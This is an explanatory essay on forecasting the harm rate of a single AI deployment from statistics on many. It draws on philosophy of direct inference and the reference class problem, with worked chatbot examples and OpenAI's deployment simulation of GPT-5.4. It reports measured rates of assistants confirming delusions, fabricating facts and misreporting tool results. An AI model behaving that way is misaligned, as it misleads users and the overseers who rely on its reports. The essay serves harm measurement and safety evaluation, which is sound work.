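# Predicting the harms of one AI deployment from statistics on many

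## From a statistic about many systems to a prediction about one

Predicting the harms of an AI deployment means estimating how often one particular AI system will do damage in the hands of its users. Regulators want such an estimate before they license a driverless taxi service, and insurers need one to set a premium. Hospitals face the same question when they switch on a new alarm, and so do developers about to release a model. The system usually has a short record or none, but these people do have statistics on a wider set of cases, such as the developer's earlier models, the same taxis in another city, or patients in other hospitals.

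So they reason from the wider group to the single case. This often works, but when it fails, it tends to fail in ways that logicians and statisticians described long before chatbots existed.

### Direct inference

Philosophers call the step from a group to one of its members direct inference, or the statistical syllogism. In its general form:

- A proportion *p* of the members of class R have property T.
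- This case is a member of R.
- So, in the absence of other information, the probability that this case has T is *p*.

The class R is the reference class. Thorn's *Two Problems of Direct Inference* gives the example of a neighbour's dog, Flint. If 5% of dogs have fleas, the probability that Flint has fleas is 0.05. Thorn points out that insurers, weather forecasters and doctors all reason this way, though few of them use the term.

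*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations that people held with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, between 12 and 19 December 2025. One category, "severe reality distortion potential", covers conversations where the assistant confirms a delusional belief or supplies fabricated information, and 0.076% of the conversations fell into it. If we pick one conversation from that week and know nothing else about it, then by direct inference, the probability that it has this feature is 0.00076, or about one in 1,300.

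The qualifier "in the absence of other information" matters because a reasonable conclusion may have to be withdrawn once somebody learns more. Such reasoning is defeasible, meaning that new facts can overturn the conclusion while every premise stays true. Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* gives the example of dropped keys. Anyone is justified in expecting them to hit the ground, because dropped things usually do, but a tornado could still carry them off.

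### One deployment, many classes

A deployment is one AI system in use. It consists of a particular version of a model, the operator's instructions, tools (such as a web browser or the brakes of a car), and safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests. It serves certain users on certain tasks over a certain period. A change in any of these may change the rate of harm, even if the product keeps its name.

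The Claude conversations give some idea of how much rates can differ. Sharma and colleagues also counted conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of three problems: distorting a user's beliefs, taking over their moral judgments, or taking over their personal decisions. The share was about 8% in conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% in those on health, and under 1% in those on software development. It was higher among more vulnerable users. It also appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025 in a separate set of conversations that users had submitted as feedback. The December sample pools several models, with only about 60% of its conversations running on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

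One deployment therefore belongs to many reference classes at once, such as deployments of the same developer's models, of the same model version, with similar users, with similar tasks, or in the same month. These classes can have different harm rates, in which case direct inference from each gives a different answer, and a forecaster needs a way to decide which one to believe.

The nineteenth-century English logician John Venn asked whether a man called John Smith, aged thirty, who lives in India and has cancer, will survive another year. Suppose that 98 in 100 men his age do, as do 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 men with cancer. All three figures can be true, and John Smith belongs to all three groups. Venn argued that any individual has an indefinite number of attributes and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes, and that logic alone does not determine which class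 to use. Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, named this the reference class problem.

A prediction can't rely only on cases that match the deployment in every respect, because there are none. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) makes this point about life insurance. No one else is identical to the applicant in every way, so the insurer has to include people who differ somehow, and there are many ways to differ. A wider class provides more data, but the cases in it are less similar.

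Roth and Tolbert think the problem shrinks for anyone who makes many predictions. Suppose two statistical models forecast which patients will return to hospital, and both fit the records equally well but disagree about thousands of people. The patients for whom the first model gives the clearly higher forecast form a large reference class. Checking what happened to them will show that at least one model is wrong about that class, so its owner can correct it. A chatbot company could do the same with predictions about millions of conversations. A regulator judging one new deployment is worse off, because the deployment is itself the individual case, and Roth and Tolbert accept that the problem remains for individual predictions.

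### Harms per what?

A harm rate is a fraction, and people argue about both halves of it.

Calculating a rate of harm requires defining which events count in the numerator. The AI Incident Database, a public collection built mostly from news reports, includes any "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). AIAAIC, another collection, requires an event that becomes public and involves a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis, according to *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025). A robotaxi that brakes late and just misses a cyclist would qualify for the AI Incident Database but quite possibly not for AIAAIC.

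The Claude study has a similar gap. Its figure of 0.076% is the share of conversations that could mislead someone. Sharma and colleagues looked separately for signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief and acted on it, and found them in 0.048% of conversations. They regard this as a lower bound, since people who act on bad advice and regret it may never return to the chat to mention it. A forecaster who applies the 0.076% to a new product is predicting how often risky conversations will occur, not how many people will be harmed.

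The bottom half of the fraction is exposure, the number of opportunities for the harm to occur: miles, conversations, alerts. Without it a count of harms is close to useless for comparison. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes the point with driverless cars, where a fleet that covers more miles has more chances to crash and may pile up more crashes while being no less reliable. For counts that depend on someone making a report, there is a third ingredient:

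reported harms = exposure × harm rate × share of harms that someone reports

If reports double in a year while use grows fourfold, and reporting habits stay the same, the harm rate has halved. If people have also become twice as likely to report the harm they see, the same doubling in reports means the rate has fallen to a quarter of what it was.

Public data on AI rarely allow anyone to separate the three. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) compared an index of AI use with an index of AI incidents and found that use was growing substantially faster, which suggests that the rate of incidents is falling. But the comparison rests on three annual data points, and the incident index counts near misses together with actual harms. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) catalogues publicly disclosed failures by AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). Its largest block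 of records comes from a single research site. Companies that disclose their failures diligently are also more visible in it, so ranking vendors by its counts would penalise the candid ones. According to the paper, none of these counts estimates how common failures are or how risky a vendor is.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) tries to correct raw incident counts. It divides them by a proxy for exposure, adjusts for the delay between an event and its report, and uses Google search trends to account for bursts of public attention. The resulting rate is better than a raw count, but it can be no better than the proxy for exposure.

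### How sure is the rate?

Even a well-defined rate is estimated from a sample, and another sample would have given a slightly different number. A confidence interval expresses that uncertainty. For the 0.048% just mentioned, Sharma and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.045% to 0.052%. If the sampling were repeated many times, about 95 in 100 intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.

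This interval is narrow because the sample is large, and 0.048% of 1.5 million is about 720 conversations. If the researchers had examined 15,000 conversations and found seven, the rate would have been about the same, but the interval would have run from roughly 0.02% to 0.10%. A narrower reference class contains fewer conversations, so the estimated rate is less precise.

However, the interval accounts only for sampling error, not for errors in rating or filtering. In this study a language model rated the conversations, and over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. This is a loose standard for counting severe cases, because an error of one level can move a conversation into or out of the count. An earlier filter also missed slightly more than a tenth of the conversations it should have passed on.

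Often the count is zero, which is good news but less reassuring than people think. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons who reported operations without complications that if an event has not occurred in *n* cases, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/*n*, provided *n* is above 30.

If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* trials in a row without an event is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher, *n* trials would produce at least one event more than 95% of the time.

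If a developer runs 3,000 test conversations and finds no severe case, that rules out rates above one in 1,000 at 95% confidence, but not lower rates. The 0.076% rate found on Claude is lower, so it is compatible with a clean run of 3,000 tests. At that rate, Sharma and colleagues calculate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would produce about 76,000 severe cases daily. The rule also holds only if the trials are independent and resemble real use, and if the tester would have noticed a failure. The rarest and worst events require far more data. According to *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, demonstrating a difference in severe crashes takes hundreds of millions of miles.

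### The specificity rule and its defeaters

The usual answer to the reference class problem is to base the prediction on the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. Thorn traces this specificity rule to Reichenbach. For a conversation about software, the rate among software conversations takes precedence over the rate among all conversations.

Other information can remove or weaken the support that a statistic gives to any prediction made this way. Such information is called a defeater, and Pollock distinguished two kinds.

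A rebutting defeater is a reason to expect a different outcome or a different rate. For example, an analyst might apply the average rate for all Claude conversations to a new advice service, then learn that its users discuss only their relationships. The 8% rate for such conversations is far above the average and directly contradicts the analyst's prediction.

An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the statistic does not bear on the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* describes it as grounds for doubting that "the usual relationship between the premises and the conclusion" holds. The apparent rise in troubling conversations during 2025 could be undercut in this way, because the data come from conversations that users chose to submit, and Sharma and colleagues allow that the mix of people submitting them may have shifted. If it did, the rise is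 poor evidence about ordinary conversations, though those may still have been getting worse.

An analyst who finds a rebutting defeater can often replace one number with another. With an undercutting defeater, there may be no replacement, and the analyst then has to collect new data or give a much wider range.

### Rate per use, chance of any harm, chance for one user

People who ask how risky a deployment is may mean any of three quantities. The first is the fraction of uses, such as conversations or miles driven, that go wrong. The second is the chance that the deployment causes the harm at least once. The third is the chance that a given user is harmed.

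Suppose a company gives an assistant to 1,000 employees, each of whom has 100 conversations with it in a year. If the 0.076% rate applies to them, the company should expect about 76 severe conversations among the 100,000. Although the rate per conversation is low, at least one severe case in the year is almost certain. Even if the true rate were ten times lower, the company would still expect seven or eight cases, and the chance of having none would be about one in 2,000.

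Neither figure gives the chance that a particular employee will have one of these conversations. If the 76 conversations were spread over 76 people, 7.6% of the staff would have had one. If two people had 38 each, 0.2% would have, at the same rate per conversation. Privacy restrictions limited Sharma and colleagues to single transcripts, so they could not tell how the cases were spread over users. They found that the rate rises with a user's vulnerability, which suggests that the cases are concentrated in some users. If so, an average over all employees would overstate the danger to most of them and badly understate it for a few.

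## The most specific reliable class, and what defeats it

Averages mislead when the cases behind them differ, and the specificity rule limits this error. *Direct Inference and Probabilistic Accounts of Induction* (Williamson 2022) quotes Reichenbach's example of a 21-year-old man who has tuberculosis. Reichenbach would judge the man's prospects by statistics on 21-year-olds with tuberculosis, not on 21-year-olds in general. Nearly everyone who writes about direct inference accepts some version of this rule, but they disagree about what to do when the specific class is small and when a case belongs to two overlapping specific classes.

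### The rule in two principles

Thorn splits Reichenbach's rule into two principles. Here, freq(T|R) is the proportion of class R that has property T, and c is the case in question.

- Direct inference: if someone is justified in believing that freq(T|R) = u and that c belongs to R, they have a defeasible reason to believe that the probability that c has T is u.
- Subset defeat: they lose that reason if they are also justified in believing that c belongs to a narrower class R′ inside R, and that freq(T|R′) differs from u.

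In the terms of the previous section, the rate in R′ is a rebutting defeater. Both principles concern what a particular person is justified in believing. A vendor that has broken down its logs by subject and a regulator who has seen only the total can therefore reach different probabilities for the same chat without either making a mistake.

As it stands, the rule allows contrived classes. Suppose 70% of dachshunds live to twelve, and consider the class made up of Flint the dachshund and every dachshund that dies before twelve. This class is narrower than the class of dachshunds, and almost none of its members reach twelve, but nobody should conclude from this that Flint will die young. Kyburg, the American philosopher who first noticed the problem, and Pollock both excluded such classes by requiring "projectable" properties, roughly those from which one can generalise. Thorn complains that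 they gave no test for which properties qualify. Under Thorn's own test, a statistic is irrelevant to a case if the only way to work out the rate is to treat that case separately from the other members of the class, as one must with Flint.

A developer builds the same kind of class by excluding past deployments because they went badly and then adding the new deployment to the rest.

### Why a narrower class should predict better

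Most advocates of the rule have thought it too obvious to need an argument, but Thorn gives one in *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes*. Thorn considers a population divided into the smallest groups that a forecaster can tell apart. Because the forecaster can't distinguish between members of the same group, they must all be given the same probability of having some property. Thorn proves that no such forecaster can be more accurate overall than one who assigns each member the rate of that property in its group.

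The proof holds for any "proper" scoring rule, meaning one under which forecasters expect to do best by reporting the probability they actually hold. Squared error is the easiest case to follow. Suppose the rate in a group is *r* and the forecaster predicts *q*. A fraction *r* of the members have the property, and each contributes an error of (1 − *q*)². The rest contribute *q*² each. The average is

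*r*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *r*)*q*² = (*q* − *r*)² + *r*(1 − *r*).

The forecaster can't change *r*(1 − *r*). The other term is zero only if *q* equals *r*, so using a broad average for a group adds the square of the difference between the two rates to the expected error.

For rare harms this penalty is very small. If the true rate is 0.6% and the forecaster predicts 0.2%, the gap adds 0.000016 to an unavoidable error of about 0.006. But the forecast is three times too low, which will matter more than the score to anyone staffing a complaints desk.

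Thorn acknowledges that the result assumes the forecaster knows the rates exactly, and that it does not cover every way of scoring. Under absolute error, for instance, a forecaster does best by predicting a zero chance of any harm that occurs in less than half of deployments. The proof also concerns total accuracy over whole groups. It extends to a single member drawn at random, but a new AI deployment is not a random draw from the old ones. Whether the proof gives any guidance about the new deployment depends on whether something relevant sets it apart.

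### Narrowness against precision

The narrowest class that contains a case contains only that case. Its rate is either 0% or 100%, and nobody knows which until the outcome occurs. If narrower classes always took precedence over broader ones, we would always have to use this class, and no statistic would be of any use.

In everyday cases the problem is milder, because the narrower class has a known rate, but a less certain one. Reichenbach required reliable statistics without saying how reliable. Alan Hájek, a philosopher of probability, has argued that this requirement is too vague to be replaced by a minimum sample size. Buchholz (2023), in *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem*, partly disagrees, arguing that a large sample is at least part of what reliability means and that, when the aim is prediction, data are reliable to the extent that they lead to accurate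 predictions.

Kyburg proposed stating every rate as an interval and giving a more specific class precedence over a broader one unless its interval contains the whole of the broader one's. In Thorn's example, 25% of Californians have degrees, and all one knows about southern Californians is that the figure lies between 10% and 40%. The probability to use for a particular southern Californian is then 25%, because the southern figure is vaguer but doesn't contradict the state figure. A class containing only the case itself has an interval from 0 to 100%, so it never takes precedence over a broader class.

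Pollock compared conclusions instead of widths. On his account, as Thorn describes it, statistics for a narrower class defeat an inference if they would support a conclusion inconsistent with that inference's conclusion. Pollock also allowed for defeaters to be defeated, in which case the original inference is "reinstated".

### An invented example: one clinic's chatbot

Suppose a clinic uses a chatbot to answer patients' questions, and the vendor supplies the record below. All the numbers are invented for this example. Every chat at the clinic is a health chat, so each class is a subset of the one above it.

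| Class | Harmful replies | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chats | 4,000 in 2,000,000 | 0.2% | 0.19 to 0.21% |
| Health chats | 300 in 50,000 | 0.6% | 0.53 to 0.67% |
| This clinic's chats | 0 in 400 | 0% | 0 to 0.92% |

(The 3/*n* rule would put the clinic's upper limit at 0.75%. The interval here is two-sided, which leaves a 2.5% chance of error at the top instead of 5% and so pushes the limit up.)

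Kyburg's rule puts the probability that the clinic's next chat produces a harmful reply at 0.6%, the figure for health chats. The clinic is the narrowest class, but its interval contains the other two, so it doesn't conflict with them and can't defeat them. The interval for health chats doesn't overlap with the one for all chats, so the health figure, which comes from the narrower class, defeats the overall figure. That leaves the clinic and health intervals, and the rule selects the health interval because it is more precise.

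The order of these steps matters. Someone who started with the most precise interval compatible with the clinic's record would pick the interval for all chats and predict 0.2%, even though the vendor has excellent evidence that health chats are three times as risky.

If the clinic's record instead showed 12 harmful replies in 400, its rate would be 3%, with an interval of about 1.6 to 5.2%. That interval lies entirely above the one for health chats, so the prediction would use the clinic's own class and rise fivefold, from 0.6% to 3%. Bad luck would be a poor explanation, because at a true rate of 0.6% the chance of 12 or more harmful replies would be below one in 100,000.

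Suppose the vendor then learns that all 12 came from one afternoon when staff were trying to provoke the chatbot. This is an undercutting defeater for the 3%, because it shows that the chats in the record don't resemble patients' chats. In Pollock's terms, it reinstates the inference from health chats, and the prediction goes back to 0.6%.

### What an interval leaves out

Thorn gives a counterexample to both Kyburg and Pollock. A company fills many urns with balls, 51% of which are red. One urn holds 100 balls, and someone inspecting it under odd lighting can establish only that exactly 49 are white. At most 51 are therefore red, and there may well be fewer. Under Kyburg's rule, the probability of drawing red stays at 51% because the urn's interval, 0 to 51%, contains the company's figure. Pollock's account gives the same answer. But the estimate should fall, because the inspection has ruled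 out every possibility above 51% and none below.

The clinic's record of 400 chats without a harmful reply is some evidence that it is safer than most. Such a record would have a 9% chance of occurring if the clinic's true rate of harmful replies were 0.6%, and a 45% chance if the rate were 0.2%. Kyburg's rule gives this evidence no weight because 0.6% lies inside the interval.

One more harmful reply can also change the rule's prediction sharply. With 5 harmful replies in 400, the clinic's interval is about 0.41 to 2.9%, which contains the interval for health chats, so the prediction is 0.6%. With 6, the interval is about 0.55 to 3.2%, which just fails to contain the health-chat interval, so the prediction rises to the clinic's own rate of 1.5%. Among 1,000 clinics that all had a true rate of 0.6%, about 35 would record 6 or more harmful replies by chance, and the rule would overestimate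 the risk at each of them by a factor of at least 2.5.

Thorn's remedy is to use an expected rate for the narrowest class, which is a weighted average of the rates it might have. In Thorn's example, 25 of the 100 soldiers in a company are non-commissioned officers. The company's command unit has ten members, and either two or three of them are non-commissioned officers, but nobody knows which. Of all the possible groups of ten soldiers from the company that include two or three such officers, about 51.5% include two and 48.5% include three. Weighting the possible rates of 20% and 30% by those shares gives an expected rate of 24.85%, which Thorn uses as the probability that a given member of the unit is a non-commissioned officer.

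This works less well when the possibilities are further apart. If the unit has either two officers or six, the method gives six a weight of only 4%, because very few arbitrary groups of ten contain six officers. The expected rate falls to about 22%, even though the higher of the two possible numbers has increased.

Almost any large group picked without regard to its contents has nearly the same rate as the whole. The weakness in applying this to reference classes is that people pick them because they suspect a difference. A random 50,000 of the vendor's 2 million chats would contain about 100 harmful replies, give or take 20, whereas the 50,000 health chats contain 300. Anyone who treated the health chats as a typical set of that size would have judged the true figure practically impossible.

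A Bayesian can repair this by estimating how much the rates of real subclasses vary, and then updating on the clinic's own record. Suppose that among clinics using the chatbot, 80% have a true rate of 0.4% and 20% have a rate of 1.4%. The average is still 0.6%, and this clinic has a 20% probability of being one of the riskier ones before any of its chats are seen. Bayes's theorem multiplies the probability of each kind of clinic by the chance that it would produce the observed record, then rescales the results to add up to one. After 400 clean chats, the probability that the clinic is a risky one is under 1%, and its expected rate is about 0.4%. With 5 harmful replies the estimate would be 1.1%, and with 6 it would be 1.3%, so the estimate no longer jumps. Insurers have long used a similar compromise between a class's rate and an individual's record.

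This calculation requires knowing how harm rates vary among clinics. In this example, if the clinic had 12 harmful replies, its own record would show a rate of 3%, but the estimate would be 1.4% because the starting assumptions allow for nothing higher. For a new kind of AI product, there may be only a handful of earlier deployments from which to learn how much rates vary, so the estimate would be only as good as a guess about how high the worst rate could be.

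### Two classes that overlap

Many deployments belong to two informative classes, neither of which contains the other. Reichenbach said to use the class of cases that belong to both. If nobody had collected statistics for that class, he declined to infer anything until somebody did.

Roth and Tolbert quote a puzzle of this kind about a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 10 of whom paid. Ten of the spectators are boy scouts, and 9 of those paid. Three are Canadians, and 2 of those paid. Alfred is the only Canadian boy scout. The chance that he failed to pay is 99%, 10% or 33%, depending on whether he is classed as a spectator, a boy scout or a Canadian. But the counts show that he paid. Nine paying scouts and two paying Canadians make eleven, and only ten people paid, so one person must belong to both groups, and only Alfred does. Raw counts can therefore settle what happens in an overlap when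 the percentages seem to leave it open, so they are worth checking before giving up on an answer.

Usually they don't, and Thorn, in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach’s Reference Class Problem*, argues that an inference is often possible even so. Robert lives in a south-facing flat on the third floor. Of residents in south-facing flats, 60% own cars; of residents on the third floor, 40% do. Nobody has figures for south-facing flats on the third floor. Thorn forms every pair consisting of one south-facing resident and one third-floor resident, and keeps only the pairs in which both own a car or neither does. If the two rates are *r*₁ and *r*₂, the share of the remaining pairs who own cars is

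*r*₁*r*₂ / (*r*₁*r*₂ + (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂)).

For Robert this gives 50%. Thorn says the specificity rule itself favours the class of pairs, because that class includes Robert paired with himself and is more specific than either original class. Kyburg and Choh Man Teng would say only that the probability lies between 40% and 60%.

Thorn's formula gives sensible results for car ownership, but not for rare harms. If 1% of the vendor's overnight chats produce a harmful reply (again an invented number), then overnight chats and health chats (0.6%) both have rates well above the overall 0.2%. There are no figures for health chats held overnight, and the formula estimates their rate at 0.006%, about one-thirtieth of the overall rate. The estimate is so low because the formula's neutral point is 50%, so any lower rate counts as evidence of safety.

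Pollock proposed a formula that also uses the rate in the whole population. If that population is all chats, the result is about 3%, because health triples the risk, overnight use multiplies it by five, and together they multiply it by roughly fifteen. Pollock's population was the set of all objects, and Thorn shows that this leads to strange results. Thorn concedes that the overall rate could plausibly matter. In the chatbot case it clearly should, since a rate of 1% is alarming or reassuring only in comparison with the normal rate.

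Even the 3% estimate holds only if the two risk factors act separately. Perhaps overnight chats are risky only because so many of them are about health, in which case the answer is closer to 1%. The methods' answers differ by a factor of nearly 500 on the same two statistics, which is a good reason to follow Reichenbach's advice and collect data on the overlap.

### Can another meaning of probability avoid the problem?

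As Buchholz notes, Hájek argued in 2007 that every common interpretation of probability faces the reference class problem, not just the one based on frequencies. Philosophers who take probability to be a physical tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome must say which features define the set-up, for example, whether it is this chatbot, this chatbot answering patients, or this chatbot answering patients at night. Those who count equally possible cases must decide how to divide up the cases, and those who treat probability as a logical relation to the evidence must decide what to include in the evidence.

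Treating probability as personal degree of belief is the most promising way to avoid the reference class problem, but Williamson shows its drawbacks. Suppose a survey finds that 17% of 21-year-olds develop a cough within a year, and we want to know how confident to be that Cheesewright, who is 21, will develop one. The strictest subjective view allows any degree of confidence that fits with one's other beliefs, so it avoids the problem only by giving no guidance. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried to narrow the choice by logic alone, and ended with a range from 17% to 50%. If beliefs have to follow known frequencies, we must again decide which frequencies to use.

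Hájek concluded that probabilities are fundamentally conditional. On this view, the chance of harm given that a chat is about health and the chance given only that it is a chat are both correct, and they don't conflict. This addresses the philosophical question, but a clinic still has to decide which of the two to act on.

Williamson adds a further difficulty: a Bayesian who follows the specificity rule to the letter ends up contradicting the laws of probability. Suppose that 97% of 21-year-olds with tuberculosis develop a cough. If Cheesewright is known to have tuberculosis, the rule gives 97%. If he is known not to have it, the narrowest class with statistics is still 21-year-olds, so the rule gives 17%. If nobody knows either way, the rule again gives 17%. But this last figure has to be an average of the other two, weighted by the probability *s* that he has tuberculosis:

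0.17 = 0.97*s* + 0.17(1 − *s*).

The only solution is *s* = 0, so the rule has made him certain not to have a disease about which nothing is known.

Williamson blames the standard Bayesian requirement that all of a person's conditional beliefs come from a single prior probability function, and defends a version of Bayesianism without it. In practice, a statistic for a broad class becomes slightly wrong for the remaining members once someone has singled out a riskier group. Without the health chats, the vendor's record has 3,700 harmful replies in 1,950,000 chats, or 0.19%. The correction is trivial here, but it would be large if health chats made up half the total, and impossible to make if nobody had counted them.

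### Choosing a class as choosing a statistical model

Lawyers ran into the reference class problem in the case of Charles Shonubi. Officers arrested him at New York's John F. Kennedy Airport in 1991 carrying 427.7 grams of heroin. He had made at least seven earlier smuggling trips, and his sentence depended on the total amount he had smuggled. The estimate put to the court used the amounts found on 117 other Nigerian smugglers at the same airport, but it could have used all smugglers at that airport or Nigerian smugglers anywhere. Shonubi also worked as a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge, and a class of toll collectors would have given a very different figure.

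Buchholz describes two proposals, by Edward Cheng and James Franklin, to treat the choice of class as a problem of statistical model selection. Each property that could define a class becomes a variable in a model, and choosing a class means choosing which variables to include. A model with too few variables misses real differences, while one with too many "overfits", meaning it reproduces chance patterns in the data and predicts new cases badly. Franklin would let an automatic procedure discard the irrelevant variables. Cheng would use the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which scores a model by how well it fits the data and subtracts a fixed penalty for each quantity the model has to estimate.

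Giving health chats their own rate improves the fit so much that any reasonable criterion would favor it. The clinic's record is 0 harmful replies in 400, and giving it a separate rate improves the fit by 4.8 on the scale that AIC uses. This exceeds AIC's penalty of 2, so AIC favors treating the clinic as its own class. The clinic's estimated rate is then zero, and the model predicts that the clinic will never see a harmful reply. The Bayesian information criterion has a penalty that grows with the amount of data. Here that penalty is about 11, so the clinic stays with the other health chats at 0.6%. If the clinic had 12 harmful replies in 400, the improvement would be about 20, and both criteria would give it its own rate.

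Model selection therefore agrees with Kyburg's rule where the evidence is strong. Where it is weak, the choice of class depends on which selection criterion the analyst uses. But the analyst must still state the penalty openly and apply it to every class alike, which someone who simply calls a class "reliable" does not have to do.

Buchholz thinks that deep neural networks, the kind of model behind most current AI, can do better in some settings. They can use thousands of features for each case, which corresponds to a very narrow class, and learn from enormous numbers of cases, which improves reliability. In many settings they also fit their training data perfectly and still predict new cases well. Roth and Tolbert reject this argument. They point out that different networks with equal overall accuracy often disagree about the same individuals, so at most one can have found the right class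 for each. Buchholz's claim is also limited to settings with a great deal of data, which excludes a clinic with 400 chats.

### Many predictions and one deployment

Roth and Tolbert argue that disagreement between two models can be used to correct them, with a guaranteed gain in accuracy. Suppose the models' predictions differ by more than five percentage points for more than 5% of people. One of the models gives the higher prediction for at least half of those people. In that group, the models' average predictions are more than five points apart, so whatever the group's true rate is, at least one model's average is off by more than 2.5 points. Correcting that error makes the model more accurate.

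The procedure then starts again with the corrected pair. Each correction reduces a model's squared error by at least a fixed amount, and squared error can't fall below zero, so the process must end. In Roth and Tolbert's worked case, the models start with a squared error of at most 0.1. After no more than about 800 rounds, and with about 34,000 cases whose outcomes are known, their predictions differ by at most five points for 95% of people, with 95% confidence. The number of cases doesn't depend on how complicated the models are or how much information they use about each person.

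A tolerance of five percentage points is fine for hospital readmissions but useless for harms that occur in 0.2% or 0.6% of chats, since a model that predicted 0.2% for every chat would count as agreeing with one that predicted 5%. Tightening the tolerance to 0.2 points in the same formula, and allowing for the smaller squared error of rare events, raises the requirement to roughly 370 million chats. The largest chatbot companies have that many, but they would also need to know which chats the harm occurred in.

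Before launch, the method can't directly help someone judge a single deployment, because it corrects predictions by checking them against outcomes, and there are none yet. It can help indirectly if the forecasters have a history. Suppose two consultants put the clinic's future rate at 0.2% and 1%, and both have made forecasts for 200 earlier clinics. The records may show that when they disagreed, one of them was usually too low. Two hundred is far fewer than the theorem requires, but a large and consistent bias would be visible. Preferring the other consultant for that reason is still a direct inference, with past forecasts as the reference class, and it fails if the new clinic is unlike the old ones.

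After launch, the clinic's chats form their own population, which can be used to compare and correct models that predict which chats will go wrong. But at 400 chats a month, collecting the 34,000 cases needed for even the loose five-point tolerance would take seven years, and the vendor will have replaced the chatbot's model long before then.

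## OpenAI's forecast of how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave

A chatbot company that replaces its model every few months has plenty of statistics before each release, but only on older models. OpenAI was in this position in early 2026, as it prepared to replace GPT-5.2 Thinking with GPT-5.4 Thinking. Before the release, its researchers took conversations that people had held with the old model and had the new one write its own version of the last reply.

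In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) call this method "deployment simulation". They used it to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in each of 20 ways, and later checked the forecasts against real conversations.

### Replaying old conversations

The method has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model, and delete everything that came after each one.
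2. Have the new model reply to each message, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. For each kind of misbehaviour, old or new, fix a grading procedure and count the replies it flags. The share of flagged replies is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same procedure on real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

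Suppose someone sent GPT-5.2 ten messages in January about a quarrel with a neighbour, and OpenAI samples the seventh. GPT-5.4 then gets the first seven messages and GPT-5.2's first six replies, and writes a new seventh reply. If it does this for 200,000 sampled messages and 50 of its replies count as harassment, the forecast is 25 per 100,000.

The grader is another language model, GPT-5 Thinking, with written instructions for each category. Fixing those instructions in advance stops the researchers from redefining harassment after they have seen the outcome. But it also means they are forecasting what the grader will flag. If the grader misses half of all harassment both before and after release, the forecast can look accurate while the true rate is twice as high. As with the Claude conversations, the grader can also flag a reply that harmed no one.

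The simulation stops after one reply, so it misses anything that builds up as users respond to the new model. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments but found no meaningful improvement.

### The right model or the right conversations

The method has two obvious rivals, and each amounts to a direct inference from a different reference class.

The simplest class is real conversations with the old model, GPT-5.2. A forecaster measures the rate of harassment in them and assumes that GPT-5.4's will be the same. Williams and colleagues call this the previous-rate baseline. The conversations are similar to those GPT-5.4 will have, but they don't show how GPT-5.4 would respond.

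OpenAI's usual safety tests use the model being released, but on conversations that don't represent its typical use. The "Challenging Prompts" in these tests are real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, reports the results and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. For example, GPT-5.4 gave a disallowed reply to 21% of the harassment prompts, but its rate in real use was 0.06%.

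To get a forecast out of such a test, Williams and colleagues had to convert one kind of rate into the other. For each category, they took the three earlier models that had both a test result and a real-world rate, and fitted a line to the logarithms:

log(real rate) = α × log(test failure rate) + β.

OpenAI then used the line to estimate GPT-5.4's real rate from its test result. The line had two unknowns and was fitted to only three models, so one unusual model could tilt it a long way. GPT-5.4 failed none of the test prompts on non-violent wrongdoing (helping with crimes such as fraud), and the predicted rate was 0.7 per 100,000 replies, but the observed rate was 11.4.

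Deployment simulation combines the new model with conversations much like those it will have. Its class is therefore the closest match to the deployment, and it is the preferred class under the specificity rule if its statistics are reliable. But researchers regenerated the replies in this class, and no user received them. The inference holds only if these replies resemble what GPT-5.4 would have written in the real product, and any difference is a potential undercutting defeater.

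### How the researchers tested it

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, from the second and third weeks after its release, and about 200,000 were with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Eleven of the 20 categories cover disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine mostly concern honesty, such as whether the model invents facts or misreports what its tools returned.

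The researchers first registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 in early March 2026, around the time of the release. They made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The final forecasts were therefore blind, but not all were made before release. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

After seeing the outcomes, the team found two mistakes in its baselines. One was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the previous-rate baseline look worse than it was. The correction removed the simulation's slight average advantage over that baseline. The results below are the corrected ones.

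### Better on direction than on size

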